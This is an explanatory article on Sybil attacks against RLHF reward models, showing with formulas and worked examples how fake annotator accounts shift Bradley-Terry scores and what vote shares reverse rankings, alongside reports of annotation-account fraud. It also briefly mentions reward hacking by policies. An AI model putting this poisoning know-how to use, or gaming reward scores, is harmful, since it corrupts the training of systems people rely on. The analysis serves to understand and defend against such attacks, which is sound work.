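# Sybil attacks on preference-based reward learning: how fake votes distort Bradley-Terry reward models

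## How pairwise votes become a reward model

A reward model is a program that gives numerical scores to an AI system's outputs. Developers fit it to people's votes on which of two outputs is better, then use its scores to train a second model, the policy, to produce outputs that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the policy is usually a chatbot. Because the scores depend on the votes, anyone who controls enough votes has some control over how the chatbot behaves. In a Sybil attack, one party seeks that control by voting through several accounts that appear to belong to different people. The effect of such an attack depends on how votes are converted into scores and on how much developers still rely on votes.

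### Why people compare instead of grading

A program can check a model's answers to arithmetic problems, but not whether a poem is any good. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert explains that developers use preferences when there is no right answer, and that they collect them as comparisons because people can reliably pick the better of two answers even when they could not have written it themselves.

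Comparisons don't require annotators to share a grading scale, because the same person judges both answers at the same time. When annotators grade each answer alone, one person's 4 out of 5 may be another's 3. According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps any grades as supplementary data.

### One vote, from annotator to policy

In Lambert's example, two chatbots answer a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. An annotator (an account that casts votes, whether or not a distinct person controls it) reads both poems and marks a preference. Anthropic's early Claude data used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which forced a choice, while Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots, allowed ties. Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and record only which answer the annotator chose.

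In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) write each row of the dataset as a prompt, two responses and a label of 1 or −1 that marks the winner. The row does not include the annotator's identity.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the rest of the standard process in a few formulas. Developers start from a model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating sample answers. They fit the reward model to the rows of votes. The policy then writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and each training step makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty grows as the policy's outputs drift from those of the starting model, which limits how far the policy can change to raise its score. The vote on the goldfish poem affects the policy only indirectly,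 by slightly shifting the reward model's parameters, which are then used to score every later poem and much else.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model. It uses the same loss function as a reward model, but replaces the score with the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. A false vote therefore affects the policy directly.

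### The Bradley-Terry formula

The step from votes to scores usually rests on a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item i has a score sᵢ, and the chance that it wins a comparison depends on the difference between the two scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score gap. Equal scores give each item a 50% chance of winning. If item i leads by 1, its chance is 1/(1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 1/1.368, or about 73%. Each further point of lead multiplies the odds by e, so the chance approaches 100% without reaching it.

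To fit the scores, developers look for those under which the recorded votes would have been most probable, a method that statisticians call maximum likelihood. In practice they minimise the logistic loss, which for a single vote is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual winner:

loss = −log P(winner beats loser)

| Score gap | Win rate of the higher-scored item | Loss if it wins | Loss if it is beaten |
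|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

A vote adds little to the loss if it agrees with the current scores and a lot if it goes against a clear favourite. The best-fitting scores minimise the total loss over all votes. With two items, if one wins 73 votes out of 100, the best-fitting gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 0.99. With more items, the best-fitting scores predict as many wins for each item as it actually had. An item that has won every vote has no finite best score, because raising its score always lowers the loss.

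Predicted win rates depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves them unchanged. Anyone who publishes a ranking must therefore fix the zero by convention. For example, the AI company Reflection ranks chatbots in an in-house contest, and its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) sets one competitor, GLM-5.2, to 1,000 points. A reward model's scores are even less constrained because the two answers in a comparison normally share a prompt, so any amount that depends only on the prompt cancels out.

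Raw scores can look odd because they have no common zero from one collection of votes to another. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained an open language model. The team used one reward model to score the answers in three public collections of votes. In HH-RLHF, a collection from Anthropic, the winning answers averaged −4.23 and the losing ones −8.41. In votes from Chatbot Arena, even the losing answers averaged 12.08. Chang and colleagues therefore warn against ranking the collections by these averages.

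Lambert doubts that a single number can capture a person's judgement of a text, because preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Reflection's data give more support for a single score. Its annotators graded answers on nine attributes, such as coverage and tone, and a single underlying quality factor correlated at 0.95 with their overall preferences. Coverage had the most weight in that factor while the policy was weak, but focus gained weight relative to coverage as the policy improved. A score that summarises one batch of votes well can therefore become outdated.

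### A table of scores and a network that scores any text

Developers use the formula for two different purposes. One is to rank a fixed list of items, which produces a table with one score per item. Sun and colleagues give the example of Chatbot Arena, which has more than 1.7 million votes on 130 chatbots, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per chatbot. With that many votes, developers can estimate each score well, and nobody needs a score for a chatbot that is not on the list.

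The other job is reward modelling, where the items are individual answers to individual prompts. Each answer typically appears in a single comparison, so N answers come with only N/2 votes. Sun and colleagues compare this with the theoretical minimum number of votes needed to fit a table of scores, which grows in proportion to N log N. A table would be useless here in any case, because one vote between two texts that appear nowhere else would push their scores apart without limit, and the table would have no scores for the new texts the policy writes.

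A neural reward model avoids this problem by computing the score from the text. A language model turns the prompt and the answer into a list of numbers, which another network turns into a score. All texts share the same parameters, so a vote on one answer also affects the scores of similar answers. Sun and colleagues prove that, given enough votes and some regularity conditions, the fitted scores approach the true ones up to an additive constant. The shared parameters make this possible, but they also let a false vote change the scores of texts that nobody voted on.

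Their proof also assumes that every answer has one true value, that each annotator perceives it with a personal bias, and that the differences between biases behave like independent random draws from a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, disagreement between annotators is noise that averages out as votes accumulate, so the usual loss does not need to include the annotator's identity. Sybil accounts break the independence assumption because ten accounts controlled by one person all share the same bias, and collecting more votes from them reinforces it.

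Repeated judgements of the same pair would expose some of this, but they cost money. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) writes that the usual pipeline treats one annotation per pair as enough, and presents evidence that it is not. Fifty people recruited through Prolific, a crowdwork platform, judged pairs from HH-RLHF and agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When Wu secretly swapped their chosen answer for the rejected one and asked them to justify their choice, they missed 91% of the swaps. Honest votes are noisy enough that a false one does not stand out as surprising.

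Reflection makes its labels more certain by having five annotators label each pair and averaging the labels of the three who agree most. This is a sensible way to handle careless annotators, but three coordinated accounts that always vote alike would decide every pair they all label.

Some developers have moved from Bradley-Terry models to generative reward models, which are language models that read both answers, write out their strengths and weaknesses, and then score each one. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report from the chipmaker NVIDIA, cites several studies in which such models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones and so reduce reward hacking, the tendency of a policy to find outputs that score well without being better. But NVIDIA trained its generative model to match preference rankings in a dataset, so it still depends on votes.

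### Where the votes come from

Developers get much of the data from annotators hired through specialist vendors. Lambert estimates that a typical contract costs about $500,000 and that much of the first batches is thrown away while buyer and vendor work out what they want. Developers can recruit large numbers of people more cheaply through crowdwork platforms such as Prolific, but they never meet them. Sanderson and colleagues note that preference data often comes from third parties and that developers cannot always verify its integrity.

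Users of a product supply votes too. OpenAI has shown ChatGPT users two answers side by side and asked which they prefer, and the research institute Ai2 collects a thumbs up or down in its demos. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, an open website, vote to rank chatbots, but their votes can also be used to train reward models. NVIDIA trained the reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano partly on a subset of a public Arena dataset of about 140,000 comparisons.

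AI systems also produce comparisons. A developer can ask one language model to judge the answers of another, or can build pairs whose winner is known in advance, such as a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA fitted a reward model to 82,000 pairs, including 10,000 from HelpSteer2 and 40,000 from HelpSteer3, two of its own public collections of human preferences. In some of the other pairs, a strong model deliberately wrote the bad answer and a weaker one wrote the good answer, which stops the reward model from simply learning to recognise the stronger writer.

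### How much current training still depends on votes

Since 2025, a good deal of training has shifted to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether, for example, a number is right or code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, explains that appealing wording can mislead a learned judge but not a checking program, though the program may still check the wrong thing. Some developers use only these rewards. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), every prompt in that model's reinforcement learning had an unambiguous programmatic check, so its developers trained no reward model that false preference votes could corrupt.

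Most assistants also have to hold conversations, which these checks don't cover. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that the shortage of reliable checks for realistic language tasks is making developers rely more on human feedback. The training recipes that companies published in 2026 mostly support this, although they use votes in only one part of training. Chang and colleagues trained their model in eight stages and put RLHF last because its reward is the easiest to game. That stage raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing test from 39% to 53%. Instead of collecting new votes for it, they used an existing open reward model and so relied on whatever comparisons its makers had used.

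Other teams still pay for new judgements. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a model trained "primarily using RLHF" so that it could pass on its conversational skill to the final system. Its training data included newly collected preferences. Reflection treats human judgements as the ultimate standard for conversation and collects new ones every two weeks, on answers to 200 to 300 prompts. It uses them to calibrate an automatic judge and a generative reward model, which then score answers at scale. Such a set-up uses few human votes, and each one affects a great many automatic judgements.

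It is hard to say how typical this is of the leading closed laboratories. Lambert calls the collection of preference data the most opaque part of modern training, and very few developers release both their data and the method behind it. Because so little is released, developers reuse the same collections heavily. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the HelpSteer3 and Arena votes that had already been used for Nemotron 3 Nano, and Chang and colleagues considered both collections for Rufus-Air before choosing prompts from HH-RLHF. The three collections that Chang and colleagues examined each held between about 38,000 and 112,000 comparisons, so a batch of false votes in any of them would enter a fairly small pool that several developers use.

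## What a Sybil attack is, and what it is not

The term comes from research on computer networks. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur studied peer-to-peer systems, in which strangers' machines store files or run calculations for one another. A user who trusts no single machine can give the same job to several and compare the results. Douceur distinguished an entity, which is a machine or its owner, from an identity, which is the name it uses on the network. One entity with many identities may receive every copy of the job, in which case comparing the results doesn't protect the user. Douceur called forging multiple identities a Sybil attack.

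Developers who collect preference votes rely on the same safeguard when they ask many annotators, and Sybil accounts defeat it in the same way.

### What Douceur proved

If no trusted agency vouches for anyone, a user can test newcomers directly by setting each one a task that uses up some resource, such as a puzzle that takes a fixed amount of computing. Douceur proved that these tests have two weaknesses. The task has to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine, so an attacker with 50 times that machine's resources can pass as 50 newcomers. Unless the user tests everyone at the same moment, even a weak attacker can also pass as any number of newcomers by doing the tasks one after another.

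The user can also accept newcomers whom existing members vouch for. If ten members are enough to vouch for a newcomer, an attacker who already holds ten identities can add an unlimited number of others. If members run their tests at different times, an attacker with the resources for only one identity can present a new name to each group of ten, gaining 100 identities among 1,000 honest members.

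Multiple identities also reduce the share of dishonest entities a system can tolerate. Douceur showed that if a system can tolerate a fraction φ of false identities, and each dishonest entity presents g of them, the system can tolerate only a fraction φ/g of dishonest entities. By this formula, a voting scheme that withstands false votes from 20% of its accounts would fail once about 2% of the people behind those accounts ran ten each.

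Douceur concluded that nobody can rule out the attack in a large system without a central authority. The authority may be explicit, like a company that certifies identities, or implicit, as when software identifies machines by network addresses that some organisation allots. An annotation vendor can act as such an authority by demanding a passport and tax details, and its security then depends on how well it checks them. A website that lets anyone vote without logging in is much closer to the situation Douceur analysed. The slowness of human work does little to limit how many accounts one person can run, because annotators rarely have to prove that they are all working at the same moment, and a language model can now do the work for them.

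### The threat model

A threat model describes an attacker's abilities, knowledge and goals. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents one for Bradley-Terry reward models. The attacker can join a crowdwork platform or an outsourcing firm, create fake accounts, put malware on real users' devices, or pay annotators. It can't alter the texts, which the developer normally chooses. Because accounts, malware and bribes all cost something, Wu and colleagues cap the number of votes the attacker can corrupt.

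For a Sybil attack, the number of accounts and the number of votes need separate figures. If Sybil accounts make up a fraction a of all accounts, and each casts k times as many votes as an honest account, then their fraction of the votes is

Sybil share = a·k / (a·k + 1 − a)

Suppose 10% of accounts are Sybils. If they vote as often as everyone else, they cast 10% of the votes. Their share rises to 53% if each casts ten times as many votes as an honest account, and falls to about 1% if each casts a tenth as many. High shares are most likely on open websites, where an automated account can vote all day while most visitors vote once or twice. On a paid platform, quotas and early bans can push the share below 10%. A developer who discovers that 10% of accounts were fake therefore knows little about the damage without also counting those accounts' votes.

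Even the Sybil share is an average over all pairs, and attackers who can choose which pairs they judge can concentrate their votes on the ones that matter to them. Under Reflection's three-out-of-five rule, Sybil accounts need three of the five places on a pair. If the platform instead assigns annotators at random and 10% of accounts are Sybil accounts, they get at least three places on only about 0.9% of pairs.

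Wu and colleagues consider attackers who know the whole dataset and the reward model's architecture, and others who know only part of the data or nothing about the architecture. A Sybil annotator normally sees only the pairs it is given, so it usually has partial knowledge. It can learn more if the developer adds its votes to a public dataset.

An untargeted attacker tries to make the whole ranking worse, while a targeted attacker tries to raise or lower chosen items. Wu and colleagues study targeted attacks, such as a company lowering the score of a competitor's product or somebody keeping a chatbot from giving information about vaccines. They judge an attack's stealth by how much the reward model's accuracy falls on ordinary test pairs. A targeted attacker can leave most pairs alone, so good overall accuracy is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the votes.

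### Other ways for votes to go wrong

An annotator who misreads a question or clicks the wrong button makes errors that are unrelated to other people's. If annotators answer at random 20% of the time, an item that would have won 73% of the votes against another item wins about 68%. The two items' scores move closer together but stay in the same order, and more votes make that order clearer. Coordinated false votes don't cancel out like this.

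Careless paid work is more harmful than random error because people who save effort tend to take the same shortcuts, such as choosing the longer answer. They can therefore bias a dataset without anyone coordinating them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined two collections of human feedback and found that annotators' inconsistencies tended in particular directions. When they dropped the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

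Sincere annotators also disagree. They may have different values or understand the question differently. For example, one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating and rewording questions to separate real preferences from answers given by people who have no preference. These tests are useful against carelessness but would probably miss a Sybil attack, because an attacker who applies a fixed rule answers as consistently as an annotator with firm opinions.

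A bribed annotator is a real and separate person, so an identity check won't detect the bribe. Wu and colleagues include bribery in the same threat model as fake accounts because the resulting votes can be identical. But each bribe involves another person who might reveal the attack, whereas one operator can add fake accounts alone. The difference between bribery and a Sybil attack is small if the briber dictates every answer.

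One person with one account may also vote strategically, for instance by marking down a strong rival of their favourite, but this becomes a Sybil attack only when the voter adds accounts. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) recall the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that every deterministic voting rule under which at least three options can win is open to strategic voting, unless one voter dictates the result.

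Someone with access to a stored dataset can reverse its labels without using an account. Wu and colleagues model attacks as reversals like these, but an attacker who adds votes through new accounts needs a different number of them. Suppose one item in a pair has 73 votes and the other has 27. Reversing 23 votes produces a tie, while new accounts would have to add 46. If the developer buys a fixed 100 votes, so that each Sybil vote replaces an honest one, about 32 are enough. The percentage of labels reversed is therefore not the same as the percentage of votes that come from Sybil accounts.

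### Two hard cases

Suppose one worker rents five accounts and answers every question honestly. This is a Sybil attack by Douceur's definition, since one entity presents five identities. It is not an attack in the sense that matters for reward models, because the worker has Sybil accounts but isn't trying to steer the scores. The developer still loses the benefit of asking several people. On a pair where 73% of people prefer answer A, the majority among five separate annotators prefers A 87% of the time. When the same worker casts all five votes, they favour A only 73% of the time and always look unanimous.

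Suppose the members of a religious community agree to vote for answers that respect their beliefs. Each account has one person behind it, so this isn't a Sybil attack, however closely the members coordinate. It would become one if an organiser collected the members' passwords and voted for them. The members' own votes can move the scores as far as the same number of fake ones, and a developer whose dataset omits annotators' identities can't tell the difference. Identity checks would let the community's votes through, as they should if the developer wants to count people. Whether a well-organised minority should have that much influence is a question about representation, which developers would face even with perfect identity checks.

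### Honest votes that still move the scores

Scores can be distorted even if every account belongs to a different person and every answer is sincere. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) studies what a collector can achieve by choosing who judges what. In its example, Alice is the stricter judge of health answers and Bob is the stricter judge of political ones. A collector who wants "unsafe" verdicts gives Alice the health answer and Bob the political one. Swapping the assignments makes milder verdicts more likely, and each person still judges one answer.

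In the experiments, the collector knew how participants had judged earlier items but not how they would judge the new ones. An algorithm predicted each person's judgement of each new item, then found the assignment with the highest or lowest predicted total. Each person's workload and the number of judges per item stayed the same, and the safety tests also preserved the demographic mix. Under these limits, it helps the collector only to know which subjects each person is strict about. Knowing that someone is strict about everything doesn't help, because that person contributes the same number of judgements under any assignment.

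Liu and colleagues used recorded judgements, so they could look up what the selected people had answered. One dataset, DICES, contains judgements of whether chatbot responses are safe. In one test, 104 people each judged three of 104 responses, and a small language model learned to predict the average verdicts. After an assignment that favoured strict judgements, the model flagged 72% of new responses as unsafe, compared with 16% after assignments that ignored past judgements. On a different split of the same data, the figures were 5% and 0%.

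In two further designs with 144 people, the flagged share was about 9 and 6 percentage points above the average of six neutral assignments. The 6-point rise could be due to chance, and an earlier comparison with two other neutral assignments showed a fall of 5.5 points. With only three judges per response, even neutral assignments can produce quite different models, so the jump from 16% to 72% is better evidence that large effects are possible than that they are typical.

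The results were steadier for a dataset in which 48 people rated hazards in videos. Steering the assignments upwards raised the model's ratings by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, and steering them downwards lowered the ratings by 3.5. The gap between the two models disappeared when Liu and colleagues shuffled the records of which videos each person had judged strictly. The gap shrank from 7.0 points to 2.8 when a rule that ignored judgements fixed half of the assignments in advance, although participants did the same amount of work.

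Both datasets consist of labels or ratings, but Liu and colleagues also prove a theorem about pairwise votes. Its smallest case has 27 people and three answers. If everyone compared all three pairs, the majority would agree with one ranking on every pair, by 15 votes to 12. If each person compares only one pair, with nine people on each, the collector can assign the pairs so that the opposite ranking wins each one by 6 votes to 3, even though everyone votes truthfully. The theorem shows that such a group can exist, but it doesn't show that real annotators are divided this way.

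Identity checks can't prevent this kind of steering. Assigning pairs by a rule that ignores votes makes it harder and gives Sybil accounts less freedom to choose which pairs they vote on.

### Fake raters in practice

There appears to be no publicly confirmed Sybil attack on a deployed reward model. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because few developers publish their preference data and training rows usually don't record who cast the vote. The closest evidence comes from a rating system with public records and from reports of fraud on annotation platforms.

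ERC-8004 is a protocol that lets AI agents register and receive ratings on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Owners cannot rate their own agents under the protocol's rules, but they can get around this by opening another account. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every ERC-8004 rating on three blockchains from the protocol's launch in early 2026 until May 13. They flagged reviewers as likely Sybil accounts if their first funds came from the same source as another reviewer's.

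| Blockchain | Reviewers | Flagged share of reviewers | Flagged share of ratings | Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | Median cost of a rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 618 | 73.5% | 41.4% | 15.8% | $0.055 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 76 | 59.2% | 96.3% | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
| Base | 3,073 | 90.6% | 92.6% | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

Flagged reviewers' share of ratings can be smaller or larger than their share of accounts. On Ethereum, a flagged reviewer left about a quarter as many ratings as an unflagged one. On BNB Smart Chain, 45 flagged reviewers left nearly all of the roughly 29,000 ratings, or about 18 times as many per reviewer as unflagged reviewers did.

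A common source of funds doesn't prove common control, since an exchange or an employer may send many people their first coins. Xiong and colleagues also found that reviewers in the largest groups moved through long series of agents and reused the same scores and tags, which suggests automation. They found no record of a payment or a task for at least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain. But the registry averages ratings instead of fitting Bradley-Terry scores, so the study can't show how much similar accounts would change a reward model. It does show what can happen where accounts are free to open and a rating costs a few cents or less.

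Most documented fraud on annotation platforms is committed to earn wages. Outlier, owned by the data company Scale AI, pays workers according to their country, so an account registered in Europe or the United States is worth more than one registered in Kenya. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters posed as buyers and sellers in the Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade these accounts. Typically, a resident of a rich country supplies identity papers and a phone number, and a worker elsewhere logs in through a connection that appears to come from that resident's country. One contact claimed to obtain ten usable accounts a day. Another, who ran a team of workers, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

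These are the traders' own claims, and some of the traders are swindlers. The reporters paid $100 for an account that never arrived. Outlier told them that it verifies every contributor's identity and monitors behaviour for fraud. But Briefly's *AI training is booming* summarises a Business Insider investigation that found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to annotation accounts, and also cites internal documents showing that Scale AI had struggled with fraudulent and duplicate accounts for years.

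Somebody who controls 40 verified accounts could carry out a Sybil attack, but there is no sign that these traders care which answer wins. One worker told AlgorithmWatch that accounts get suspended for poor work, which gives renters a reason to answer well. Many of them are probably more like the honest worker with five accounts than an attacker.

Deliberate sabotage does occur on a small scale. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) mainly describes contractors fired for letting AI do their work. But one contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, admitted to sometimes picking the worst response on purpose. The contractor doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. That doubt is reasonable for someone with one account, but someone with 40 could have more influence on the ratings.

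## How false votes shift Bradley-Terry scores

How far an operator with 40 accounts can move a ranking depends on how the fit combines those accounts' votes with everyone else's. For a table with one score per item, simple calculus gives a property of the best-fitting scores that determines the effect.

### Predicted wins match actual wins

In a vote between items i and j, let p be the probability that i wins under the current scores. As i's score increases, the training loss falls at a rate of 1 − p if i wins the vote and rises at a rate of p if i loses. When p is 0.95, a win therefore pushes i's score up with a gradient of size 0.05, while a defeat pushes it down with one of size 0.95.

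Over all of i's votes, these pulls add up to its actual number of wins minus its predicted number. At the best fit the total is zero for every item, because otherwise a small change in some score would lower the loss. The best-fitting scores therefore satisfy

wᵢ = Σⱼ mᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ

where wᵢ is the number of votes that item i won, mᵢⱼ is the number of votes between i and j, and pᵢⱼ is the predicted chance that i wins one of them.

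Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, call this condition the retrodictive criterion because it requires the model to "predict" results that have already happened. They also show the reverse, that imposing the condition and otherwise assuming as little as possible about the win rates leads to the Bradley-Terry formula.

False votes affect the scores only by changing each item's total wins or the number of votes on each pair. Suppose that in three votes A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. If an attacker reverses all three, each item still has one win and one loss from those votes, so no score changes. To distort the scores, an attacker has to take wins away from some items and give them to others.

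An item's score also depends on the strength of its opponents. Suppose item X wins 50 of 100 votes against an opponent with a score of 1, item Y wins 60 of 100 against an opponent with a score of 0, and both opponents have enough other votes to keep their scores fixed. X gets a score of 1 and Y gets ln(60/40), or about 0.41, although Y won more often.

A single false vote can greatly change the score of an item that has never lost, because no finite score fits its record best. If the item has beaten one opponent in all 20 comparisons, one added defeat lowers its lead from infinity to ln(20), or about 3. Developers can keep scores finite by adding a penalty on large scores to the training loss, but predicted wins then match actual wins only approximately.

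### Equal comparisons give the order of total wins

If annotators judge every pair equally often, the fitted scores rank items by total wins. If A has a higher fitted score than B, then A has a better predicted chance than B against each of the other items, and a better than even chance against B itself. A's predicted wins must therefore exceed B's, and since predicted wins equal actual wins, A must have won more votes.

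Ranking items by their average win rate against all the others is a voting rule called the Borda count. In an ordinary Borda election, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, in preference learning, fitted Bradley-Terry scores rank items by their Borda counts, whatever the hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects a vote but that the reward model never sees, such as the annotator's identity. The theorem assumes unlimited votes, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a free choice of score for every item. It doesn't require votes to follow the Bradley-Terry formula, which makes it useful for studying attackers, whose votes usually don't.

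A simulation illustrates the result with options whose values run from 0 to 1. All voters agree on the options below 0.8. Above that point, half the voters value an option at twice its nominal value and the other half at zero. An option of 0.9 is therefore worth 0.9 on average, but it wins only about half of its comparisons, the same as an option worth 0.4. The fitted scores followed the win rates, not the average values. Each vote counts the same however strongly the voter feels, and a Sybil account's vote counts just as much.

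The theorem's assumptions rarely hold in full. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) relaxes one of them by letting the developer draw the answers for comparison from any distribution. The fitted model then ranks answers by their win rate against a typical draw from that distribution, so an answer's rank depends partly on which rivals the developer tends to generate. The Borda rule is also harder to see in real reward modelling because annotators vote on only a few of the possible pairs, and a neural network can't give every answer the score that best fits the votes.

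### Sybil accounts that flip honest answers

The effect of a given Sybil share depends on how the accounts vote. Write e for the Sybil share, and suppose it is the same on every pair. In the simplest kind of opposition, the operator judges each pair as an honest annotator would and then submits the opposite answer. If an item wins a fraction p of honest votes, its overall win rate becomes

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

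Suh, Tan and Zhao (2016) analyse this kind of voting in *Adversarial Top-K Ranking*. Flipped votes multiply each item's margin above or below an even split by 1 − 2e, where e is the Sybil share of the votes. At a Sybil share of 30%, margins shrink to 40% of their former size, so an item that won 60% of the honest votes now wins 54% of all votes. At 50%, both items in every comparison are equally likely to win a vote. Careless annotators who click at random on a fraction 2e of the votes shrink margins by the same factor, so on average a flipped vote does as much harm as two random ones.

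If all pairs get equal numbers of votes, total wins shrink towards the average in the same way, and the ranking stays the same until e reaches one half. But the scores move closer together, and large gaps shrink most. With e at 0.3, no item can win more than 70% of the votes against another, so the votes on any single pair can't imply a gap of more than ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. A true gap of 1 becomes 0.37, and a true gap of 3 becomes 0.76.

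This uneven shrinkage can reverse the ranking of two items when annotators don't compare all pairs equally often. Suppose X's true score is 4 points above Z's, Y's is 3 points above Z's, and M's is 1.5 points above Z's. Annotators compare X with Z, Y with M, and M with Z, but no other pairs. If 30% of votes are flipped, X's estimated lead over Z shrinks from 4 points to 0.81. Y's estimated lead over Z is the sum of Y's lead over M and M's lead over Z, which each shrink from 1.5 points to 0.52, for a total of 1.04. Y now ranks above X, even though the better item still wins the majority of votes in every pair compared.

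A developer who knows e can undo the squeeze by subtracting e from each observed win rate and dividing by 1 − 2e, but the division also magnifies random noise. Suh and colleagues prove that the number of votes needed to identify the best items grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)². A Sybil share of 30% therefore requires about 6 times as many votes as a clean dataset, a share of 40% requires 25 times as many, and a share of 45% requires 100 times as many. If the developer also has to estimate e from the votes, the number of votes their method needs grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − 2e). Suh and colleagues leave open whether a better method exists.

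### Sybil accounts that always back the worse item

An operator who flips honest answers wastes some votes. Honest annotators sometimes prefer the worse item, and whenever the operator's own judgement goes wrong in this way, flipping it produces a vote for the better one. An operator who knows the true order can avoid the waste by voting for the worse item every time. The better item then gets no Sybil votes at all, and its win rate falls from p to

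(1 − e)p

If a fraction e of the votes are Sybil votes against an item that honest annotators prefer with probability p, the item's expected vote share is (1 − e)p. The majority reverses when this share drops below one half, which happens when p is below 1/(2(1 − e)). For a pair taken alone, this means the ranking reverses if the true score gap is smaller than −ln(1 − 2e). At a Sybil share of 30%, any gap below 0.92 reverses, so an item that honest annotators prefer 71% of the time receives the lower score.

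| Sybil share e | What a true gap of 1 becomes with flipped votes | What it becomes with always-oppose votes | Always-oppose votes reverse gaps below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| 30% | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| 40% | 0.19 | −0.25 | 1.61 |

Always-oppose voting lowers the better item's win rate by e(1 − p) more than flipped voting does. This difference is largest between evenly matched items, where an honest judgement is little better than a guess, and almost disappears when one item is much better than the other. Closely matched items are therefore the most vulnerable to an attacker who knows the order.

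That knowledge is easy to get for a public ranking of chatbots, since anyone can look up which one has the higher score, but harder to get for two new poems. Suppose an operator identifies the better answer with probability q and votes against whichever answer it judges better. The better answer's win rate is then (1 − e)p + e(1 − q). If q equals p, the operator judges no better than the crowd, and the formula reduces to the one for flipped voting. If q equals 1, it reduces to the one for always-oppose voting. An operator with access to a good reward model could probably reach a q between p and 1.

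In *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022) study Byzantine voters, who may coordinate and vote in whatever way does most harm. They call the assumption that attackers merely flip honest answers "significantly weaker" than their own. They also prove that even always-oppose voting defeats Rank Centrality, a common algorithm for estimating Bradley-Terry scores. When all voters are honest, the algorithm's relative error approaches zero as the numbers of items and votes grow. But if a fixed fraction of voters always oppose, then for some sets of true scores the error stays above a fixed level, however many votes the developer collects. The attackers in this proof know the true scores, but they don't need to know how others voted or which pairs the developer chose.

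Correcting for the wrong kind of attacker can make the estimated win rate less accurate. If honest annotators prefer the better item 62% of the time and always-oppose accounts cast 30% of the votes, the item's win rate falls to about 43%. A developer who assumes the accounts flipped honest answers and applies the correction for e = 0.3 will conclude that the true win rate is 34%.

### Four items under attack

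A worked example shows how these effects combine in a ranking. Four items, A to D, have true scores of 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. Annotators judge all six pairs equally often, and the Sybil accounts always vote for the worse item. The example assumes unlimited votes, so chance does not affect the scores. The table gives the fitted scores, with D's score fixed at 0.

| Sybil share | A | B | C | D | Order |
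|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | A, B, C, D |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0 | A, B, C, D |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0 | A, B, C, D |
| 30% | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.008 | 0 | A, B, C, D |
| 35% | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0 | D, C, B, A |

The order holds at a 30% Sybil share and is completely reversed at 35%. Because every pair has the same number of votes, average win rates are enough to find the exact shares at which the items swap places. Honest voters give A a win rate of 72.4% and B one of 57.7%, so A leads by 14.7 points. Sybil accounts never vote for A and vote for B only against A, which is one of B's three comparisons, so B leads by 33.3 points among their votes. The two leads cancel out when the Sybil share is 14.7/(14.7 + 33.3), or about 30.6%. C and D swap at the same share. B and C swap last, at 31.6%, which completes the reversal.

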